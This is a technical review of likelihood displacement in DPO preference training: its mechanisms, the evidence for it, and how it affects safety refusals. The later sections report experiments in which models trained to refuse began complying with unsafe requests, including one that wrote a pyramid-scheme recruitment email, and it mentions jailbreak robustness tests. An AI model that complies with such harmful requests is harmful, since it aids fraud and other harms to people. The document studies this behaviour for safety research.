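Suppose a model can phrase a clear refusal in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.05%, and one of them is the preferred response in the dataset. Training could have either of these results:

| | Before training | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred wording | 0.05% | 0.005% | 5% |
| All clear refusals | 50% | 74.5% | 20% |

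In the first result, 100 wordings rise to 0.7% each and the other 900, including the preferred one, fall to 0.005%. The preferred response is ten times less likely, but the model gives a clear refusal more often. Averaging over many preferred responses doesn't remove the problem, because even if the dataset contained all 1,000 wordings equally often, their average log probability would still fall by 1.8. In the second result, the model has memorized the preferred wording, which is now 100 times more likely, but the other 999 have fallen to 0.015% each, so the model refuses less often.

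Real models can shift probability between similar responses too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* finds that many preferred responses become less likely under DPO, and that a response similar in meaning to the preferred one becomes noticeably more likely.

### Evidence that the fall is often harmless

Models often improve while preferred responses become less likely. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B with DPO and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10. Llama's score rose from 5.64 to 6.51 and Qwen's from 5.88 to 6.88, although the average likelihood of preferred test responses fell.

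Keeping preferred responses more likely did not by itself raise these scores. Yang and colleagues also trained a variant of DPO that pushes the dispreferred response down slightly less. Perplexity on preferred test responses, which is lower when a model assigns the text more probability, was 19.0 for DPO and 4.5 for the variant. These values correspond to typical token probabilities of about 5% and 22%. At this setting, the variant scored 6.44 on MT-Bench with Llama, slightly below DPO, and tied with DPO on Qwen, though other settings of the variant did better than DPO.

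Pipano and colleagues found something similar after one epoch of training. Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, reduced the fall in the preferred response's likelihood, but it scored almost the same as DPO on MT-Bench (7.924 against DPO's 7.925). DPO also had a negligible lead on AlpacaEval 2, another test of general instruction following.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied how the likelihood of preferred responses relates to model performance. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using three preference losses with six settings each, and used a reward model to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best results usually came at intermediate likelihoods. A curve fitted the relationship much better than a straight line, with a typical error about a quarter smaller.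 A moderate fall in likelihood was associated with more varied answers and better results, but a larger fall was associated with worse results.

### Evidence that it can do damage

How likely the preferred response should be depends on the task. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, models that gave the preferred responses a higher likelihood answered more factual questions correctly. A factual question may have only one good answer, so when that answer loses probability, there are fewer good alternatives to receive it than there would be for an open-ended request.

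The harm is larger in mathematics. Llama-2-70B-Chat solved 55.6% of Pang and colleagues' test problems before training and 61.8% after DPO, even though the recorded correct solutions became less likely. Adding a loss term that directly raised the likelihood of those solutions increased accuracy to 73.1%. Training the model to imitate the correct solutions, without any preference loss, gave 65.2%, and DPO starting from a model trained this way reached only 60.3%. Besides preventing the fall in likelihood, the extra term gave the model more training on correct solutions, so displacement may not account for the whole difference.

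Longer training can make the damage severe. Pipano and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred each trained model's summaries to those of the starting model:

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, the preferred responses became steadily less likely over these epochs, and the summaries became worse than the starting model's. Under SquaredPO, the likelihood fell less, and the summaries were no worse than the starting model's, but hardly better.

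This pattern doesn't prove that the fall in preferred likelihood caused the damage, because longer training also moves a model further from its reference and gives it more chances to overfit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimization, in which the training objective improves while real quality declines, for three preference methods at different KL divergences.

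Harm can also occur without displacement. In the InternVL3 experiment, DPO lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image, from 88.5 to 86.9. Yet the likelihood of the preferred responses ended training above its starting level. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the decline in likelihood from its peak, which a developer who checked only for a fall below the starting level would have missed.

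Razin and colleagues still provide the clearest evidence of catastrophic displacement, because they identified which responses gained probability. Besides the single-token cases, they found that training a model to prefer some refusals over others could make it refuse less often.

### Which measurements would tell the two apart

The most direct way to test whether a drop in the preferred response's probability is harmful is to generate responses to the same prompts before and after training and have a judge decide whether each one is as good as the preferred response. The share that passes estimates the total probability of good responses. If that share holds steady or rises, the drop is probably harmless for those prompts. For mathematics, an automatic check of the final answer can replace the judge.

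Detecting rare harmful answers requires many samples. If a model gives no harmful answers in 300 independent attempts at a prompt, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. An average over prompts can also hide a few prompts on which the model has become much worse, so developers need to examine the results for each prompt.

Developers can also measure the probabilities of specific other responses, including paraphrases of the preferred response, responses with the opposite meaning and common outputs of the newly trained model. This shows which of these responses became more likely, but it doesn't cover responses they didn't check. When the answer is a single word, they can add up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and other variants.

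Developers can get an early warning from training logs if they plot the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses separately, as well as the gap between them. The plots need to use held-out data and show each log probability relative to the reference model.

Shi and colleagues propose two further signals: the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when their probabilities are similar, and the total probability of those tokens. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose and then fell, and it often began to fall when answer quality peaked. Under a hinge loss, total probability fell as quality declined. Neither signal requires a judge, but they can't identify a bad answer, since entropy also falls when a model becomes more confident in a correct one.

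Researchers could test whether displacement itself causes harm by comparing models that have the same KL divergence from the reference model but assign different likelihoods to the preferred responses. If the models that assigned lower likelihoods gave worse answers, KL divergence could not explain the difference.

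## Why do both responses lose probability, and where does it go?

A language model computes all its responses with the same parameters. An update that makes the dispreferred response less likely can therefore make the preferred one less likely too, especially if the two are similar.

### When one update lowers both responses

The gradient of a response's log probability is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how quickly the log probability rises as that parameter increases. Let s_w be the gradient for the preferred response and s_l the gradient for the dispreferred one. A small training step on one record moves the parameters in the direction d_w s_w − d_l s_l, where the weights d_w and d_l depend on the loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive how fast each log probability then changes:

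$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) = d_w\|s_w\|^2 - d_l\langle s_w, s_l\rangle$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) = d_w\langle s_w, s_l\rangle - d_l\|s_l\|^2$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. It is large and positive when two long gradients point in similar directions. ‖s‖² is a gradient's inner product with itself, or its squared length. In the first equation, the first term is the direct effect of pushing the preferred response up, and the second is a side effect of pushing the dispreferred response down. The preferred response becomes more likely only if the direct effect is larger than the side effect.

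DPO gives both gradients the same weight, so whether each response's log probability rises or falls depends only on the gradients' lengths and inner product. Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the dispreferred one, and the inner product is 5. The preferred log probability then changes at a rate proportional to 4 − 5 = −1, and the dispreferred one at a rate proportional to 5 − 9 = −4. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between their log probabilities grows at a rate proportional to 3, so the loss falls. With equal weights the gap can't shrink, because its growth rate is proportional to the squared length of s_w − s_l, which can't be negative.

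Other losses weight the gradients differently. The table shows the same example with d_l fixed at 1:

| Weight on the preferred response, d_w | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

The preferred response gains probability while the other loses it only if d_w is between 1.25 and 1.8. This range narrows as the gradients' directions become more alike and vanishes when they are identical. Chen and colleagues use the range to design a correction that rebalances the weights during training.

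An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so DPO lowers the preferred response's probability only if the dispreferred response has the longer gradient. A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so long responses tend to have long gradients. Unlikely tokens also contribute more than likely ones. With respect to the softmax inputs, the gradient for a token with a probability of 1% has a length of at least 0.99, compared with at most 0.14 for a token with a probability of 90%. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses makes their tokens more likely, which shortens their gradients. This may be why Pang and colleagues saw correct solutions lose more probability under DPO when the model had first been fine-tuned on them.

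Chen and colleagues measured the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses while training Pythia, Mistral and Qwen models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that the two usually pointed in similar directions. On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO and IPO often lowered the probability of both responses. CPO, a loss that adds a term for imitating the preferred response, sometimes raised both. The equations describe very small steps on a single record, and the researchers use them to predict only the direction in which the probabilities move.

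The same calculation works for any other response z. Under DPO, its log probability changes in proportion to

$$\langle s_z, s_w\rangle - \langle s_z, s_l\rangle$$

A response therefore gains probability if its gradient has a larger inner product with the preferred response's gradient than with the dispreferred one's. Nobody can check this for every possible response, so researchers have looked for simpler rules to predict which ones do.

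### Tokens that lie along the embedding difference

Razin and colleagues base their rule on the last step of the network's computation. The network turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding W_z, and the token's softmax input is the inner product of W_z and h. Their proofs treat both the hidden embeddings and the unembeddings as parameters that training adjusts directly.

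Theorem 1 covers a single record whose responses are one token each. The preferred token's log probability changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_w, W_l\rangle + \sum_{z \neq w,l} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle$$

The first term is large when the preferred and dispreferred tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when the unembeddings of other likely tokens lie in the direction W_w − W_l, which points from the dispreferred token to the preferred one. Theorem 2 shows that this direction also determines which other tokens gain most. The log probability of each other token z changes by an amount proportional to ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩, plus a term that is the same for all of them.

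This happens because a training step moves the hidden embedding in the direction W_w − W_l. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembeddings of (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, −1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes". The first number could represent agreement, with "Never" expressing stronger disagreement than "No". If "No" is the preferred token and "Never" the dispreferred one, the difference is (1, 1). Adding that difference to the hidden embedding has these effects:

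| Token | Change in softmax input | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −2 | 80% | 12.8% |
| Never | −4 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Yes | +2 | 10% | 87.0% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rose from 8 to 59, as the label required. But moving away from "Never" also moved the model away from disagreement, so "Yes" gained most of the probability.

The example leaves out the other half of the update, which changes the unembeddings. That half always raises the preferred token's probability, so displacement occurs only if the movement of the hidden embedding lowers it by more.

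To see how closely real updates follow the preferred token, Razin and colleagues split W_w − W_l into a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six combinations of model and token pair they measured. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16. Most of this update was therefore not along the preferred token's unembedding, so unrelated or opposite tokens could gain probability, although the lengths do not show that the perpendicular part points toward "Yes".

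### A similarity score for whole responses

In longer responses, the hidden embedding at every position matters. Theorem 3 adds a term for each pair of positions, equal to the inner product of their hidden embeddings times a coefficient between −2 and 2. When the coefficients are positive and the embeddings point in similar directions, pairs that join the two responses push the preferred one down, while pairs within the preferred response push it up. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of the coefficients were positive, on average across three models and two datasets. They simplified the formula by setting all of them to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

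$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the dispreferred one. The score has the same form as the condition for the preferred response's log probability to fall under DPO, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall. Computing the score takes one pass of the data through the model and no training.

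Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on 5,000 records from UltraFeedback. They ranked the records by score and took five subsets of 512, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on each subset for one epoch of DPO, and repeated this three times. In every model, the higher a subset's CHES score, the more displacement it caused. Preferred responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring records and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones. Experiments with the AlpacaFarm dataset and with IPO gave similar results.

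They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity: normalized edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. Pal and colleagues had shown in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement, but neither measure predicted it here. At almost every percentile of either measure, the preferred responses became more likely, and the few decreases were small. Edit distance probably fails because it ignores how the model represents the text. Two refusals can share few words and still have similar hidden embeddings, while changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong.

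Part of the success of CHES may come from response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the two responses' hidden embeddings were positive, so each extra token in the dispreferred response tends to raise the score. Suppose every hidden embedding were the same unit vector. A preferred response of 100 tokens and a dispreferred one of 150 would then score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −7,500, although the embeddings would contain no information about the texts. High-scoring records did often have longer dispreferred responses, and low-scoring ones longer preferred responses. Neither of the two rival measures was length itself, so the test doesn't show how much the embeddings add beyond length. For filtering safety data, Razin and colleagues used a version that averages the embeddings instead of summing them.

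Training on records for other prompts can also lower the probability of a preferred response. This can happen when one record prefers a token that another rejects, but Razin and colleagues prove that it can also happen without such a contradiction. Suppose the preferred answer to a prompt is "Yes", with a probability of 60%, while "Sure" has 20% and "Maybe" 5%. A record for a similar prompt prefers "Sure" to "Maybe". If training on that record raises the softmax input of "Sure" by 1 and lowers that of "Maybe" by 1 on both prompts, "Yes" falls to 46% on the first prompt. "Sure" gains more probability than "Maybe" can lose, so the rest must come from the other answers, including "Yes".

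### What happened in the single-token experiments

When answers are one token long, researchers can read the probability of every possible answer directly and see where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model would say a given statement, such as one claiming that ends justify means. They first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on 1,000 such prompts with short answers like "No", "Never", "Yes" and "Sure". Each DPO run then used one randomly chosen prompt for 100 steps, with up to ten runs per pair of tokens. They discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

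In these experiments, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in OLMo-1B. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were among the tokens that gained probability. These figures show the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged across runs, and the first number is not the probability before training.

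The table lists tokens that had one of the three largest probability gains in a run, measured from the start of training. It gives each token's average gain in percentage points and the number of runs in which it made the top three. Many tokens also have a version that starts with a space, which is a separate token in the vocabulary.

| Step | OLMo-1B, "No" over "Never" | Llama-3-8B, "Sure" over "Yes" |
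|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Yes" +40 (8 of 8 runs); "No" +27 (4 of 8) | "Sure" +79 (4 of 5); "Perhaps" +34, "Maybe" +23, "Never" +15 and "No" +11 (1 of 5 each) |
| 25 | "no" with a space +90 (8 of 8); "No" with a space +9 (8 of 8) | "Sure" +85 (5 of 5) |
| 100 | "No" with a space +44 (8 of 8); "no" with a space +40 (8 of 8) | "Sure" +86 (5 of 5) |

In OLMo-1B, the opposite answer gained probability in every run, but only early in training. After five steps, the model often gave the wrong answer. By step 25, nearly all the probability was on other ways of writing "no", so the model gave the right answer with a different token.

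The Llama-3-8B result is weaker. "No" and "Never" were each among the top gainers in only one run of five. "Sure" dropped to 0.39 during training but finished far above its starting level, so the drop isn't likelihood displacement by the researchers' definition.

Large drops also occurred without the first round of fine-tuning. The probability of "Sure" in the original Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to almost zero while the researchers were training the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". By step 25, "certain" with a space had gained 93 percentage points, but by step 100 "Sure" had recovered to 99 points above its starting level. Rafailov and colleagues had suggested that the earlier fine-tuning causes preferred responses to lose probability, and Tajwar and colleagues had blamed limited model capacity or many training examples. None of these conditions is necessary for a large drop, since this one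 occurred without the earlier fine-tuning, in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on one example.

### The squeezing effect

Another explanation is that pushing the dispreferred token down moves probability mainly to tokens that are already likely. According to Razin and colleagues, Ren and Sutherland proposed this "squeezing effect" as the cause of likelihood displacement. Ren's later *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the name for a side effect of badly applied gradient ascent, which here means training that raises the loss on an unwanted response.

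The effect follows from the softmax function. If each token has its own softmax input, a gradient step of size η that lowers the log probability of token l changes the inputs by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

The likeliest tokens get the largest increase. Suppose that A has a probability of 60%, B 30%, C 9% and D 1%. One step of size 2 against D has the effect in the third column:

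| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After also pushing B up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75.2% | 20.6% |
| B | 30% | 20.6% | 76.2% |
| C | 9% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| D | 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

D had only 1% probability to lose, so most of A's 15-point gain came from B and C. If B were the preferred response, this could explain why it became less likely.

However, DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If B is preferred to D, that push raises B's input by η(1 − p_B) and lowers every other token's input by η times that token's probability. The two pushes cancel for A and C, and together they raise B's input by η and lower D's by η. The last column shows the result. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, with one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, DPO never lowers the preferred token's probability. Ren and Sutherland analysed the same setting, so squeezing can't explain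 displacement there.

The proof does not rule out squeezing in longer responses. The upward and downward pushes cancel only where both responses have the same preceding text. After the responses diverge, training lowers the probability of each dispreferred token in a context that never occurs in the preferred response, so no upward push offsets it. Squeezing can then shift probability toward the most likely continuation of the dispreferred text. This may also change answers that begin differently, depending on how much the network shares between contexts.

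Some of the evidence fits squeezing poorly. When "No" began its largest fall in OLMo-1B, its average probability was 0.85, so it was usually the most likely token, and squeezing would have raised its probability further. Squeezing would also have raised the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, which instead fell from 0.99. The measurements by Shi and colleagues are mixed. Squeezing should concentrate probability on a few tokens, which lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution. Entropy eventually fell under DPO and IPO, which fits squeezing, but the total probability of the most likely tokens fell under a hinge loss, which contradicts it.

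### Repeating the word that makes the difference

Fisch and colleagues study a much simpler language model, in which DPO favours repetitive text. Their bag-of-words model gives each token one number, θ, and draws every token of a response independently from the same distribution, so the probability of a response depends only on how often it contains each token. Because every position uses the same numbers, training on a token at one position changes its probability at every position.

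Training starts with every θ at zero. DPO on a single pair then moves θ in proportion to the difference in word counts between the preferred and dispreferred responses. Suppose the vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "film", and the only label prefers "good film" to "bad film". The word "film" appears in both, so its number stays at zero. The number for "good" rises, and the number for "bad" falls by the same amount:

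| θ for "good" | "good film" | "bad film" | "good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 16.3% | 2.2% | 44.3% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0.01% | 90.3% |

The preferred response becomes more likely at first, but "good good" gains probability much faster and eventually displaces it. Fisch and colleagues prove the general pattern in two propositions. The first gives an upper limit on the preferred response's probability. This limit falls with every step if the two responses' counts differ for more than one token, but it starts at 100%, so the probability can still rise for a while. The second shows that the preferred response never becomes more likely than a response of the same length made up only of the token with the largest count difference.

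The propositions are purely theoretical, and real language models take word order into account. They learn that a word becomes less likely after it has just appeared, which should limit this kind of repetition. Still, Geng and colleagues observed something similar when they applied DPO to pairs that favoured three bold headings over two. Headings spread through almost the whole text, even though no response in the data looked like that.

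### Where the explanations disagree

All three explanations are special cases of the general formula for how training on a pair changes other responses. They differ in what the responses share. In the embedding account it is the hidden embedding, in the squeezing effect it is the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, and in the bag-of-words model it is the use of the same word probabilities at every position. A real network has all of these features to some degree, so more than one mechanism can operate at once. They lead to different predictions in simple cases:

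| Case | Embedding difference | Squeezing effect | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" preferred to "Never", with "No" already at 85% | "No" can fall, with "Yes" or another form of "no" gaining | "No" gains | "No" gains |
| Two long refusals that differ by one word | Depends on the embeddings and could include compliance | The likeliest continuations gain | Repeats of that word gain |

The single-token experiments found that probability fell in the first case, which only the embedding account allows. This is the best evidence for any of the three accounts, but it is indirect. Razin and colleagues do not report how closely the unembeddings of the tokens that gained probability matched the difference W_w − W_l, so the experiments don't test the ranking in Theorem 2. The theorem also describes a single moment in training. The hidden embedding and unembeddings then change, which may be why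 "Yes" gained first and other forms of "no" later.

The embedding account gives no simple prediction for whole responses. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how any response's probability changes, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and they could not say which sign is typical. CHES can therefore identify records that are likely to lower the preferred response's probability, but not which responses will gain it. A developer could predict that by sampling from the model before training if the squeezing account is right, or just by comparing the words in each pair if the bag-of-words account is right.

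Probability can move to responses outside the data even when no language is involved. In a small synthetic test by Xu and colleagues, DPO roughly doubled the probability of one such response. The prompts were arbitrary codes and the responses were only numbered options, so repeated words could not have caused the rise. The network's hidden layers could have, as in the embedding account.

Ordinary normalization could also have contributed. Suppose a dispreferred response starts at 50% and a preferred one at 5%. Lowering the softmax input of the first by 1 and raising that of the second by 1 cuts their combined probability from 55% to about 42%. Every other response becomes about 30% more likely, whatever its quality. Xu and colleagues give the response's probability only before and after training, so their results can't separate these causes.

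## Has lost probability reached harmful outputs?

Lost probability has reached harmful outputs in at least one experiment. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, and both began to comply with far more of them. Among other experiments, preference training lowered safety in some, raised it in others and left it unchanged in one. When safety falls, displacement is only one possible cause.

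### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They took the prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set of 450 unsafe requests. They dropped 15 that lacked human-labelled answers, trained on 85% of the rest (about 370) and kept about 65 for testing.

Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the winner. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

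One epoch of DPO had these effects on the training prompts:

| | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Average change in the preferred response's log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Llama refused about three in four unsafe requests before training and about one in three afterwards. IPO gave similar results.

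In one example, the prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Llama declined and offered other help in both of its original responses. After training, it wrote the email.

A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this result, though developers often accept some loss of safety for a more helpful model. Every prompt was unsafe, and the labels favoured refusal whenever only one of the two responses was a refusal.

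### Why the labels did not count against harmful answers

A pair of refusals contains no harmful response, so its label can't directly make harmful responses less likely. The other pairs did contain compliant responses, and when both responses complied, DPO treated one as preferred. Those pairs alone might have caused the fall in refusals.

Razin and colleagues checked this by training separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals. Each set lowered the refusal rate, as the full dataset had, so even models trained only on refusals complied more often. Choosing the preferred refusal at random led to similar results.

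The preference data contained no harmful responses, but both models had complied with a fifth to a quarter of the requests before preference training. Compliance was therefore already a likely alternative to refusal.

The DPO loss leaves the choice between refusing and complying especially free when two refusals begin with the same words. Let u be the shared opening, and let v_w and v_l be the parts that differ. The probability of the opening cancels:

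$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi(u\mid x)\,\pi(v_w\mid x,u)}{\pi(u\mid x)\,\pi(v_l\mid x,u)}=\log\frac{\pi(v_w\mid x,u)}{\pi(v_l\mid x,u)}$$

The same cancellation occurs in the reference model. In one of the Gemma examples, both refusals begin "I cannot provide". The loss for that pair is the same whether the model opens its answer that way 80% of the time or 20%. A response that begins with those words will usually be a refusal, so the pair doesn't constrain how often the model refuses. Training can still change the refusal rate through the network's shared parameters.

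### What prevented the fall

Razin and colleagues tested three remedies. In the first, they trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, meaning the pairs whose responses had the least similar hidden embeddings. In the second, they kept all the pairs and added a supervised term that rewards the model for imitating the preferred response. In the third, they replaced the pairs with "gold" ones written by a variety of other models, in which people had labelled one response as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal.

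| Training | Change in preferred log probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |
| DPO with the supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering worked better than the supervised term, even though the preferred responses still became much less likely. A change of −27.7 in log-probability makes an exact response about a trillion times less likely. The models nevertheless refused more often, so other refusals must have gained probability. The displacement that remained after filtering was therefore not catastrophic. A developer who judged the remedies by the likelihood of the preferred responses would have ranked filtering last.

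Filtering kept only 5% of the 370 pairs, or about 18. Keeping up to 15%, or about 55 pairs, gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the filtered models trained much less, because with a batch size of 32, one pass takes a single update for 18 pairs and about 12 for the full dataset. The experiment did not include an equally small random sample to control for this. Less training could explain a smaller fall in refusals, but not a rise. Second, the gold runs used one-fifth the learning rate of the others, although that alone wouldn't explain why the preferred responses became more likely instead of less.

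Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. The filter was therefore, in large part, selecting pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, which a developer could do with the refusal labels alone.

### Pairs with the same safety label

Xu and colleagues tested that kind of filter on SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons that records which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. They treated the more helpful response as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer response otherwise. They started from a Llama-2-7B model that had been trained on the Alpaca dataset to follow instructions. They scored the results with two published models that they had not used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators had released.

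| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the starting model | 99.5% | +1.69 |

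Unlike in the refusal experiment, plain DPO made this model safer. The model started out unsafe, and many of the pairs contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. But DPO left almost half of the model's responses unsafe, and removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label made it considerably safer.

These improvements may not have come from reducing displacement. Supervised training on safe responses raised the final safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a closer match between the model's own responses and the preference data, but the extra training also directly taught the model to give safe answers. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), harm rates after DPO were also 8.2% to 10.1% higher when training began from the original instruction-tuned model than when it began from one with further supervised training.

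When both responses in a pair are unsafe, DPO can do harm without any displacement, because raising the probability of the preferred response makes an unsafe answer more likely. If displacement also occurs and both unsafe answers lose probability, the model could even become safer, depending on which responses gain it. The rise from 71.8% to 80.8% therefore doesn't show that displacement had been a problem.

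Pairs with two safe responses are the closest match to the pairs of refusals in the other experiment. Removing them raised the safety rate by another 15 points, which is consistent with displacement towards unsafe answers. But the preferred response in these pairs was the more helpful one, and learning to be more helpful can make a model more willing to answer a dangerous question. Removing these pairs also left only pairs that contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one, so all of the training was about safety. Xu and colleagues did not report how the preferred responses' probabilities changed, so we can't tell from their results how much each cause contributed.

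Removing the safe pairs more clearly reduced helpfulness, which fell from +2.46 to −2.86, below the starting model's score. Two safe answers may differ greatly in usefulness, and a developer who discards every such pair loses that information.

In iterative DPO, the model generated new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and the latest policy became the reference model for the next round. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. PPO also trained on fresh responses, and it reached 99.5% starting from the original Alpaca model, without the extra supervised training. The PPO model was also much more helpful than the iterative DPO model. The labels in the unfiltered dataset were therefore good enough to train a safe and helpful model. There are theoretical reasons to expect fresh samples to help, but the methods compared here also differed in training algorithm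 and amount of computation.

### Later cases in which safety fell

Safety can also fall when the preference data are mostly about other things. Geng and colleagues report safety scores for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had finished supervised training. DPO on the mixed Tülu 3 preference data lowered its average score from 93.2 to 87.3. One component score dropped from 87.7 to 68.7, but the score on XSTest, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from similar-sounding harmless ones, rose from 90.7 to 92.9.

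Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) report a larger fall in refusals in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. All six then received the same supervised training, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Before DPO, the versions refused harmful requests at almost the same rate. DPO then lowered the average refusal rate on three tests by 32.2 percentage points in the version whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the version whose pretraining ended with safety text.

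Every version used the same DPO data and loss, so the difference between 32.2 and 24.0 points must come from the networks that DPO started from, although tests before DPO did not reveal it.

The order of the pretraining data mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two more versions on the same web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first. But safety text had almost no benefit when the researchers added it to a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The same small amount of text would therefore be unlikely to protect a fully pretrained model.

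The experiment also shows that refusals can fall without preference pairs. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two of the versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 16.9 points in the version that had ended on web text and by 6.1 points in the one that had ended on safety text. This training had no preferred responses, so displacement between labelled responses could not have caused the drop. To attribute a drop in refusals after DPO to displacement, researchers therefore also need to show that the preferred responses lost probability and that harmful ones gained it.

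A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean proportionally more harm. After DPO, the web-text and safety-text versions refused at clearly different rates, but a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in harmfulness between them. The version that refused more also rejected more harmless requests. Razin and colleagues measured refusals but not how dangerous the new answers were, although their examples include detailed help with harmful requests.

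### Cases in which safety rose or did not change

DPO often makes models safer. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) studied four models, from GPT-2-Medium to Llama-3.1-8B, and DPO reduced toxic output in all of them.

The broadest counterexample comes from *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026), which combined five safety datasets totaling 259,000 pairs. It measured robustness as the average share of attacks that failed across several jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DPO on all the pairs raised robustness from 74.6% to 97.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 61.6% to 74.4% for Gemma3-1B. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on subsets of 30,000 pairs, and training on a random subset cut the success rate of one automated attack from 81.7% to 6.5%.

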